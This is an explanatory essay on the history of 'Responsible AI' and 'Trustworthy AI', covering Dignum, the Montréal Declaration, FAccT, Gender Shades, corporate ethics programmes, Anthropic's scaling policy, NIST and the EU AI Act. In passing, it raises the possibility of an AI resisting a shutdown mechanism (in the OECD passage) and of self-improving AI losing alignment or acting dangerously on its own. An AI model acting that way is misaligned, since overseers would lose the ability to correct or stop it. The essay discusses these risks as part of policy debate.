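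*Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) traces the concept of Responsible AI to these principles, and *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook for project teams, still teaches them as a "forward-looking approach to responsibility". Responsibility in this sense begins before anything has gone wrong, like a parent's responsibility for a child. People who want Responsible AI usually also want the kind that courts mostly deal with, which is responsibility for harm that has already happened, like a driver's for a crash.

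Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Delft University of Technology, did as much as anyone to bring the word "responsible" into AI research. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017) proposed three principles: accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability meant that a system's decisions must follow from its algorithms in a way that someone can explain and justify. Responsibility covered both people's role and the system's ability to answer for a decision and identify mistakes. Transparency meant that outsiders can inspect how the system decides and what happens to its data.

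Dignum asked who is to blame if a self-driving car harms a pedestrian. She listed the maker of the sensors, the developer of the software, the authorities who allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its settings, and the car itself, because it had learned its behaviour from experience. In 2017 she did not rule out blaming the car. Like the machine ethicists, she wanted machines that could reason about human values, and she held that no system is truly intelligent unless it understands responsibility.

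Five years later, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) denies that the aim is to give machines responsibility and so relieve people of theirs. She compares an algorithm to a recipe, which cannot make an apple pie by itself. The pie depends on the cook and the ingredients, and an AI system depends on the people who chose its data, trained it and put it to use. An organisation therefore also has to answer for its decision to use AI for a given task. Dignum still wants systems that can take values into account and explain their reasoning, but she now treats this as something people owe to other people.

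The phrase "responsible AI" remained rare in research papers for some time. *Responsible AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) dates the earliest literature to around 2017. It collected 17,799 articles published from 2015 to October 2023 on subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability in AI, and only 380, about 2%, referred explicitly to "responsible AI". It found no agreed definition, and its own covers both people and machines. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) treats Responsible AI as one of three layers of AI safety and defines it largely by qualities a system should have, such as fairness and transparency. Such a definition makes it easy to forget Dignum's point that the responsible party is a person.

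### The Montréal Declaration

The Université de Montréal presented a first draft of a declaration on responsible AI at a public forum in November 2017. CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* reports that over 500 residents, experts and others took part in the consultations. The organisers also asked for opinions on the internet and in bookshops, according to The Conversation. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2015 open letter, sat on the steering committee. The university published the final text on 4 December 2018. The draft's seven values had become ten principles, and the additions included the environment.

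The ninth principle of the Montréal Declaration (2018) is that AI must not lessen human responsibility. Under this principle, only human beings can be held responsible for decisions based on a machine's recommendations. Where time permits, a person should make the final decision on anything that affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, and a person must always make any decision to kill. Other principles give the public a role. For example, authorities should have access to the code, and people should know when a decision about them came from an AI system.

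But under the same principle, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used a reliable system if it was used as intended. Suppose a reliable triage program, used correctly, wrongly sends home one patient in ten thousand, and the patient dies. The program cannot be responsible, and the developers and doctors are not to blame, so the family has nobody to hold to account. This may be fair to the doctors, but the family could still deserve compensation, which many countries give to people injured by vaccines. The declaration's principles do not mention compensation.

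### The fairness, accountability and transparency community

Other researchers came to the subject from inside machine learning. On 12 December 2014, eleven days before MIRI announced its agenda for aligning superintelligence, a leading machine-learning conference in Montréal hosted a one-day workshop. Hardt and Barocas wrote in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* that the workshop addressed "growing anxieties" about the use of machine learning in decisions on jobs, schooling, health care and policing. They cited a White House review from that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it.

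NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* lists the questions for a day's workshop, including how to define fairness formally and whether a program stays accurate once people know what it looks for. For example, if a lender's program favours applicants who have moved house only once in ten years, people may begin to leave addresses off their forms. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had left her job in 2011 to study such questions, attended. Writing as mathbabe (2014) in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, she was delighted that the workshop existed, because as far as she knew hardly anyone had been interested when she started.

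By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference in New York with 17 papers, and the organisers expected over 450 people (ACM FAccT, 2018). They gave one prize to a mathematical paper on how much a fairness rule reduces accuracy, and another to a case study of a program that helps a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls. Google and Facebook were among the funders. In 2020 the organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and a session for criticism of the field itself (hongsupshin, 2020, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*). The conference took its present name, FAccT, immediately afterwards.

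A dispute about a program used in American courts had shown the researchers how hard fairness is to define. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the program, which estimated how likely defendants in a Florida county were to reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, it had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risks, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The company behind the program replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were broadly right, and mathematicians soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness.

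### *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made the community famous, tested simpler programs, which guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In two well-known collections of photographs used for testing face analysis, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new collection of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, roughly balanced by sex and skin type, and ran three commercial programs on it. The table gives the share of faces that each program classified wrongly.

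| Company | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of about 50%. The companies could easily have missed the problem, because an average over mostly lighter-skinned faces hides it. Suppose a program is wrong about 30% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the test photographs, the overall error rate is

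0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%,

which looks excellent. If they make up a fifth of the photographs, it is 6.8%.

One objection is that the African and Nordic parliaments may have published photographs of different quality. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African members, whose photographs were more uniform, and the gap remained. The figures describe 2017 products that the companies soon replaced, so they are no guide to current systems. The method of testing each group separately has remained more useful. The photographs also raised a question of responsibility. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, no longer distributes them because European data-protection law now covers many of the faces, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

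### Institutions and power

Such a product can still do harm after its error rates are fixed. A program that recognises every face equally well is more useful to a police force that wants to identify everybody at a protest. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) note that the fairness community had become more willing to discuss cases like police facial recognition, where having no system might be better than any technical improvement. Many in that community think the harm often comes from whoever decides to use a system, and from the fact that the people it is used on have little power.

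Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, mentions programs that set the wages of delivery riders and drivers to maximise a platform's profit. Wages can fall too low to live on without any engineer having made a mistake. The program is still aligned in Christiano's sense, because it does what its owner wants. A minimum wage or a union might remedy the problem without any change to the code.

Power also affects which problems people work on. Dignum complains that people think they can address a problem if there are data about it, and otherwise don't treat it as a problem. For example, an employer might have years of records on how quickly each worker packs boxes, but none on how many workers have hurt their backs. A consultant asked what AI could improve would therefore suggest faster packing. The Montréal Declaration goes further than most company documents in addressing power, since one of its aims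 is that AI should help eliminate domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge.

An engineer could fairly object that she cannot end domination in the time she has to release a product. The view can also become too general to guide anyone, because if everything depends on power, no particular person has to do anything different. The community's better work avoids this by naming particular decisions and the people who made them. Its members have also worried about their own influence. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reviewed the conference's papers and surveyed members, partly to find out how the research could do more good outside universities.

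Another limit of this view, which its holders seldom discuss, is that an explanation after the event is useful only if someone is left to hear it. The extinction that Yudkowsky feared would leave no one. Forward-looking responsibility would still apply, and people who study existential risk would say that it is the only kind that would. They and the holders of this view have argued at length about which harms deserve attention first.

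### The word in companies

Companies took up the language of responsibility after their own staff and customers objected to what they were doing. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They comprised seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

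- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights

The list of exclusions was the more valuable part because outsiders could check it. A journalist can find out whether a company has sold a weapon, but nobody can tell whether it has tried hard enough to be socially beneficial. The exclusions also had gaps. Software that routes supplies to an army is not a weapon, and software that analyses drone footage might not count as one either.

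In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. It now promises human oversight, testing, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and says it will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values, including on national security. Someone who thinks democracies need better weapons than their enemies can accept this argument and consider the new principles more responsible than the old ones. The word "responsible" does not determine which set of principles is better, and the Pentagon uses it for its own AI programme.

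Microsoft put more effort into procedure. Zhang and colleagues describe how it attached targets and step-by-step instructions to each of its six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. The second version of its *Responsible AI Standard*, published in June 2022, has 17 goals. The fairness principle alone gives engineers almost no practical guidance, but the standard requires them to identify the groups who might get worse service, measure the difference, and either reduce it or explain in writing why it remains.

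### How a programme handles one product

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that picks out the job applications worth reading. Under a responsible AI programme like Microsoft's, the team starts with an impact assessment, in which it writes down what the tool is for, who will use it, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. The people affected include rejected applicants, who will never see the tool. The team also has to consider whether employers need such a tool at all, or would do better with a shorter application form.

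Because the result affects people's livelihoods, the project then goes to reviewers outside the team, who ask for a test on 1,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The program shortlists 150 men (30%) and 100 women (20%). The women's rate is about 0.67 of the men's, and American employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The team discovers that the program marks people down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have because they looked after children. Without that factor, it shortlists 140 men and 120 women, and the ratio rises to about 0.86.

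The reviewers cannot stop there, because equal shortlisting is only one idea of fairness. Imagine that in another trade 50 of every 100 applicants from group A can do the job, but only 20 of every 100 from group B, perhaps because few people in group B could afford the training. Let t be the share of capable applicants whom the program shortlists, and f the share of incapable ones. If the program treats capable people in both groups alike, and incapable people too, then it shortlists equal numbers from each group only when

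50t + 50f = 20t + 80f,

which means t = f. Such a program shortlists incapable applicants exactly as often as capable ones, so it is useless. The company has to decide which kind of equality to give up. Andrus and colleagues call such choices normative judgements, meaning that they depend on values and not only on measurement. The arithmetic cannot make the choice, so somebody has to make it and put their name to it.

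Many companies now publish a short statement of what a model is for, what its makers tested it on and where it does badly. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed this kind of documentation in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A statement for the sorting program might warn that nobody has tested the program on applicants over sixty. An employer who uses it on those applicants anyway takes on more of the responsibility.

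Finally, a manager decides whether to release the program, delay it, restrict it or drop it. In this case he might sell it only to employers who agree that a recruiter will read a sample of the rejected applications, and repeat the test every three months. These conditions depend on the customers. A tired recruiter with 400 applications to read may approve whatever the program suggests, and the manager who released it will probably not be there to see it.

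The applicant is still in a weak position. Deepak P points out that when an AI system rejects someone for reasons tied to race or sex, the victim usually has to prove it. If the system gives no reason for its decision, she has no basis for a complaint. Publishing the source code would hardly help her, because she needs the grounds for her own rejection. It would also be useful to know what goal the employer set for the program. A company can follow its internal procedure in full without providing either piece of information.

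### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for a company's use of ethical language or committees to look responsible while avoiding binding rules or real change. They usually argue that internal principles help companies persuade legislators that no law is necessary, and that the people who apply those principles lose whenever they get in the way of something important to the company. The best-known examples of the second problem come from Google.

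On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of eight people to consider hard questions about its AI work. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met. The episode shows incompetence more clearly than bad faith. But even if the council had survived, it would only have given advice at a few meetings a year, and Google could have ignored it.

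The second, more serious case involved Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and by 2020 co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and several colleagues had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which criticised large language models for their energy use, for the prejudices in the web text they learn from, and for fluency that readers mistake for understanding. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

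Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. That may be a fair criticism of a draft, but academic reviewers routinely make such criticisms, and authors normally get to answer them. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for moving files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence about how Google had treated Gebru. FAccT then suspended Google's sponsorship and published the paper at that year's conference.

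People who run internal responsible AI programmes reply that their work has changed products. When Microsoft published its responsible AI standard in 2022, it withdrew features meant to infer people's emotions, sex and age from their faces, partly because scientists disagree about what expressions reveal about feelings. Twitter's researchers studied the program that cropped photographs for previews and found that it favoured women over men by 8 percentage points and white people over black people by 4. Twitter published the results in 2021, concluded that people were better at deciding how to crop a photograph, and stopped cropping most photographs automatically.

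These are real changes, but they cost the companies little. Cropping photographs was not how Twitter earned its money, whereas language models were already important to Google's search engine when Gebru criticised them. These are only a few cases, and companies rarely announce the products they decided not to build, so the full record may be better than the public one. Companies can also easily end these programmes. Elon Musk dismissed most of the Twitter team after buying the company in 2022, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid off a team that helped designers apply its principles, though it kept its central Office of Responsible AI.

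*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test about a year later. The three companies named in the first study had all cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The named companies had to explain themselves to customers and newspapers, a forum they had not appointed. This publicity seems to have led them to improve their products without having the same effect on their competitors, although five companies are a small sample and companies update products for many reasons.

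Ethics washing is also an easy charge to make, because any step short of a law can look like a way of avoiding one. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that critics should not dismiss moral argument just because companies misuse it. Employees need moral language to object to a product they think is wrong. The Google employees who objected to Maven in 2018 cited the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", in their letter to Pichai, and Google later decided not to renew the contract.

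### Responsible scaling

In September 2023 Anthropic used the word "responsible" in connection with a different kind of harm. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting dangerously on its own. "Scaling" here means training larger and more capable models. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs.

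The policy was a series of conditional promises. Anthropic would test its models for specified dangerous abilities. If a model had one, or if the company could not rule it out, Anthropic would have to put the corresponding safeguards in place before releasing the model. If it could not do so in time, it would pause.

The policy applied the method of Responsible AI to the fears behind AI alignment. It required a company to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop, much as the British research council had done with the balloon, even if nobody knew whether a model's goals were good. Under the policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against misuse and theft, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make weapons of mass destruction.

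Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

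Supporters of the change argue that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. The least scrupulous companies would then build the most advanced models, and the careful company would lose its influence over the others. This argument is plausible, but it was just as plausible in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. The new condition is least likely to hold in a close race, when every company has the strongest reason to neglect safety. Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is, and it withdrew the earlier promise without needing anyone else's permission.

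## Trustworthy AI: governments set conditions for relying on AI

A company can withdraw its promises, so people who depend on its AI may want assurances from someone else. Governments and standards bodies offer these under the name Trustworthy AI. They list conditions that AI and the people responsible for it should meet, such as accuracy, fairness and human oversight, and treat AI that meets them as fit to rely on. Most of these lists are voluntary, but the European Union has made much of its list legally binding.

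Microsoft had already made the word "trustworthy" famous in ordinary software. On 15 January 2002, after a year of well-publicised computer viruses, Bill Gates sent every full-time employee a memo with the subject "Trustworthy computing". He wanted computing to become "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony", and he told employees to choose fixing a security problem over adding a feature. His reason was commercial, since good features would not matter "unless customers trust our software". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with some mockery. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as an example of good work, and The Register remarked that the change had taken years of public humiliation.

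Gates described trustworthiness as much broader than security. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), a company security expert recalls that the executive Craig Mundie proposed four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business practices. The last concerns a company's conduct rather than its software. *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, welcomed the goal but warned that trust "has to be earned" and that progress towards it is harder to judge than progress through a list of features.

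Security engineers also distinguish "trusted" from "trustworthy". A trusted part of a system is one whose failure can break the system's security, whether or not it deserves trust. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001) gives the example of an intelligence officer caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The officer is trusted but not trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a government that persuades people to trust AI helps them only if the AI is trustworthy.

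### Why the European Commission chose the word

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared that December. It argues that people will not take up AI unless it is demonstrably worthy of trust, and that without that uptake Europe will lose the economic and social benefits, an argument close to Gates's. The group also hoped to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI", and repeatedly wrote of "Trustworthy AI made in Europe".

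Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, explained the commercial reasoning more bluntly in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics. He said nobody wanted to admit that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology. He suggested that trustworthy products might give Europe a selling point if buyers could not trust American and Chinese ones on ethical grounds. Metzinger thought the basic idea was exactly right, although he had become the best-known critic of the guidelines.

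The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft. The Commission published a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on the same day. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is both technical and social, because a well-meant system can still do harm if it breaks down or if people use it in an unsuitable setting.

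The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements. The last column of the table applies them to a program that sorts job applications.

| Requirement | In a phrase | For the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and step in | A recruiter can overrule a rejection |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate and secure, and has a fallback plan | A person reads the applications if the program fails |
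| Privacy and data governance | Data are sound, and only those entitled to them have access | The employer does not collect applicants' private messages |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with AI | Applicants learn that a program sorted them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone | A blind applicant can complete the form |
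| Societal and environmental well-being | The system is sustainable and good for society, including future generations | The employer considers what happens if every firm buys the same program |
| Accountability | Outsiders can audit the system, and people can get redress | A rejected applicant can challenge the result |

The draft had ten requirements. The group later merged several and added the one on society and the environment. It warned that the requirements can conflict. For example, checking whether a hiring program is fair to a minority may require the employer to record who belongs to that minority, which means some loss of privacy. In the draft, the group asked organisations to document such trade-offs but gave no formula for settling them.

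It is more specific about accountability. Compensation may be enough when a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to pay, but someone who has suffered discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much. Organisations tested a list of practical questions during 2019, and in July 2020 the group published a revised version that AI developers and users could use to assess themselves.

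### Metzinger and the missing red lines

For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members about how the group had reached its text. Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had been responsible for drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

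According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document, and the word "non-negotiable" was also removed. The final version refers instead to "concerns" and "tensions", which organisations should weigh against one another. In slides for a meeting at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) objected that some situations may offer no ethically acceptable trade-off. He also complained that only 4 of the 52 members were philosophers, while 23 came from companies. Klöver and Fanta count 26 from industry, including lobbying associations.

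The December draft supports part of his account. It discusses all four subjects as "critical concerns", and a note records that the members could not agree on how serious these were. But the draft was already mild. It called for a transparent procedure and an opt-out where authorities score citizens in a limited area such as schooling, and it noted that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to bystanders. So some of the softening presumably happened before the public saw any text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as the leading opponent of the red lines. Klöver and Fanta's article therefore does not include that side's reasons.

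The group also removed a section on long-term risks. A footnote in that section had warned that an AGI able to improve itself "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in. Yudkowsky had been writing about this problem since 2000. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The final text has only a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that the group did not adopt.

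The group had reason to keep the section. It wanted its guidelines to guide future technology, and a low probability is a poor reason to leave a possible disaster out of a document about risk. The case for cutting the section was that the draft described these risks as speculative and probably very unlikely, and that a company with a biased hiring program could do nothing about them.

Metzinger described the exercise as ethics washing and said that Europe needed binding rules. Defenders of the guidelines answer that the group had no power to ban anything and never meant its text to replace legislation. The draft states explicitly that the guidelines are neither a substitute for regulation nor an attempt to deter it. In a separate policy report in June 2019, the same experts recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. Klöver and Fanta, who criticized the process, found the guidelines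 "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. Even Metzinger called them the best document in the world on the subject.

The charge of delay has some support. The group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time, and this gave the companies several more months without binding rules. But if companies hoped that talking about ethics would prevent a law, they failed, because the Commission proposed one in April 2021.

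### The OECD, the United States and China

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and several non-member countries also signed up to them. In the heading, "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", "responsible" describes how people should look after AI, and "trustworthy" describes what the AI itself should be. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human values and fairness; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

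The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots and image generators became popular. The new text addresses false information that AI can spread. It also calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This resembles Russell's off switch, but the OECD relies on people to provide the mechanism and does not consider whether the machine would have an incentive to keep it working.

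In December 2020 President Trump signed an executive order on the use of trustworthy AI in the federal government, based on the familiar reasoning that adoption of AI depends on public trust. Agencies had to follow nine principles, including that their AI be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, and they had to list how they used it. Listing uses is a modest requirement, but it lets outsiders learn, for example, that an agency uses a program to screen claims, and then debate whether it should. The order excluded defence and national security systems, where a mistake may be deadly.

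Congress had also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency best known for measurement, for a voluntary framework that any organisation could use. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
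- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity comes first because the other characteristics are of little use without it. A hiring program that cannot tell good applicants from bad ones is useless even if it is private, secure and easy to explain. The framework describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so strong encryption does not make up for a program that discriminates.

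NIST's framework divides the work into four functions. An organisation sets up rules and responsibilities (govern), works out what the system is for and whom it could harm (map), tests it (measure), and acts on the results (manage). A hospital that wants a program to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight might decide under "map" that missing a patient is far worse than a false alarm, and under "measure" count both errors on its own wards. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, within the law, so the hospital rather than NIST decides how many missed patients are too many. Almost any organisation can use the framework as a result, but two hospitals can follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same program.

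Engineers often use "trustworthy" in a narrower sense, closer to the one in Gates's memo. A 2020 report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, quoted on the Luxembourg government website Portail Qualité, starts its list of characteristics with reliability, availability, resilience and security. Chen and colleagues call AI trustworthy if it works as intended, withstands disturbances and operates securely. A hiring program that reliably carries out an employer's prejudices could therefore be trustworthy in their sense but would fail the European requirements.

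China's government has also used the equivalent term. In June 2019 the G20, of which China is a member, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. In September 2021 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI, one of which is to ensure that AI is "controllable and trustworthy". Under this norm, people can decline an AI service, stop dealing with it at any time and shut the system down, so that AI always stays under human control. The norm does not specify how far people can refuse a system that the state uses on them. In 2019 Metzinger had argued that China's use of such systems for mass surveillance ruled it out as a source of serious ethical guidance.

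### How human oversight became a legal duty

The Commission set out its plans for a law in a White Paper of 19 February 2020, without waiting for the expert group to finish. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, learned of it from the press. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They praised the Commission for keeping the ideal of trustworthiness and liked its plan to have products assessed before sale. But they objected to dividing AI into high-risk and low-risk sectors, because a program outside the chosen sectors could enter the market unexamined and cause harm later.

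One of the stated purposes of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Its preamble refers to the seven requirements of 2019, but the Act does not define "trustworthy". It mostly sorts systems by what people use them for, and its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

The 2019 guidelines called for human oversight of such a program, but a software company could ignore them. The Act requires the company to design the program so that a recruiter can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The company also has to help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. The employer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also tell applicants that it is using such a system,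 and in many cases they can ask for an explanation of the program's part in a decision. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The company that makes a hiring program normally checks for itself that it has met the requirements, much as it would have done with the voluntary list. But it must now keep records that an authority can inspect, and it faces consequences for a false claim. Other parts of the 2019 list remained voluntary. On environmental sustainability, for example, the Act only encourages companies to adopt codes of conduct.

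These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into already regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The applicant in the example therefore cannot yet use her right under the Act. Companies had argued that they could not prepare because the technical standards were late, which was true, but the delay also rewards those that had prepared least.

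The Act also restored some of the prohibitions that Metzinger had wanted. Since February 2025 it has banned several kinds of social scoring. It also forbids the police to use real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as a search for a missing child. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as autonomous weapons. The 2026 amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which will apply from 2 December.

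### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger's most basic objection was to the term "trustworthy AI". In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense" because only human beings can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

The objection rests on philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier recalls that Immanuel Kant took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had overslept, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. They relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them. Trust, on this view, involves an expectation of goodwill or commitment, which is why someone who breaks it can wrong us. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that AI can have neither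 the feelings nor the responsibility that trust requires. A patient can therefore rely on a diagnostic program, but should keep her trust for the doctors and the company behind it.

Metzinger's objection had a practical point, though it might seem to be only about usage, since people call a car trustworthy without expecting it to care about them. Reliable AI can help an untrustworthy company or government do wrong more effectively. For example, a police force might want to identify everybody at a protest, and people who hear that its program is "trustworthy" may forget to ask whether the police are.

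The expert group answers that "trustworthy" describes the whole arrangement of people, rules and technology. The 2018 draft already lists several things people need to be able to trust: the technology, through how people build and use it; the laws and norms that govern it; and how businesses and public bodies are run. By this standard, an untrustworthy police force does not have trustworthy AI, however accurate its program is, because the assessment includes the police.

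This answer, the group's best, deals with Metzinger's example and fits Mundie's view that business practices are a pillar of trustworthy computing. But it also means that the same program may be trustworthy in one police force and not in another, so nobody can sell it as trustworthy before knowing who will use it. A product keeps its label whoever uses it, so "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" makes sense as a label only if trustworthiness depends mainly on the software, which is incompatible with this answer.

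### Acceptable to whom?

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU equates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks, and accuse it of "overselling its regulatory ambition". The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable. But people's trust in a system also depends on many other things, such as how the institution using it has treated them in the past, so they may trust it more or less than it deserves.

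Suppose that recruiters working alone wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants and a new program wrongly rejects only 3%. With 20,000 suitable applicants a year, the program makes 600 such mistakes where the recruiters would have made 1,000. Its maker could reasonably judge the remaining risk acceptable. Now suppose that ten employers buy the program, and that it judges the same applicant in the same way each time. Those 600 people will fail at all ten. If ten recruiters made their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them would wrongly reject a given suitable applicant would be

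0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about one in ten trillion. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the true figure would be higher, but the program could still shut out far more people completely while making fewer mistakes overall. An applicant would have good reason to distrust it even if an expert approved of its average.

The EU can fairly reply that regulators also approve medicines and aircraft by asking whether the risks are acceptable, and that most people fly without needing a better theory of trust. But people fly partly because investigators have publicly explained decades of crashes and airlines have had to act on the findings. The makers of hiring programs have no comparable record yet, and when a program wrongly rejects an applicant, the mistake is much harder to notice than a plane crash.

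## Do the terms name one problem or several?

A researcher who fears superintelligence and a lawyer who represents rejected job applicants both want to stop AI from harming people. On one view, their terms are different names for a single problem, and the divisions between their fields are historical accidents. Fairness research and alignment research began at about the same time but developed with separate conferences and funders.

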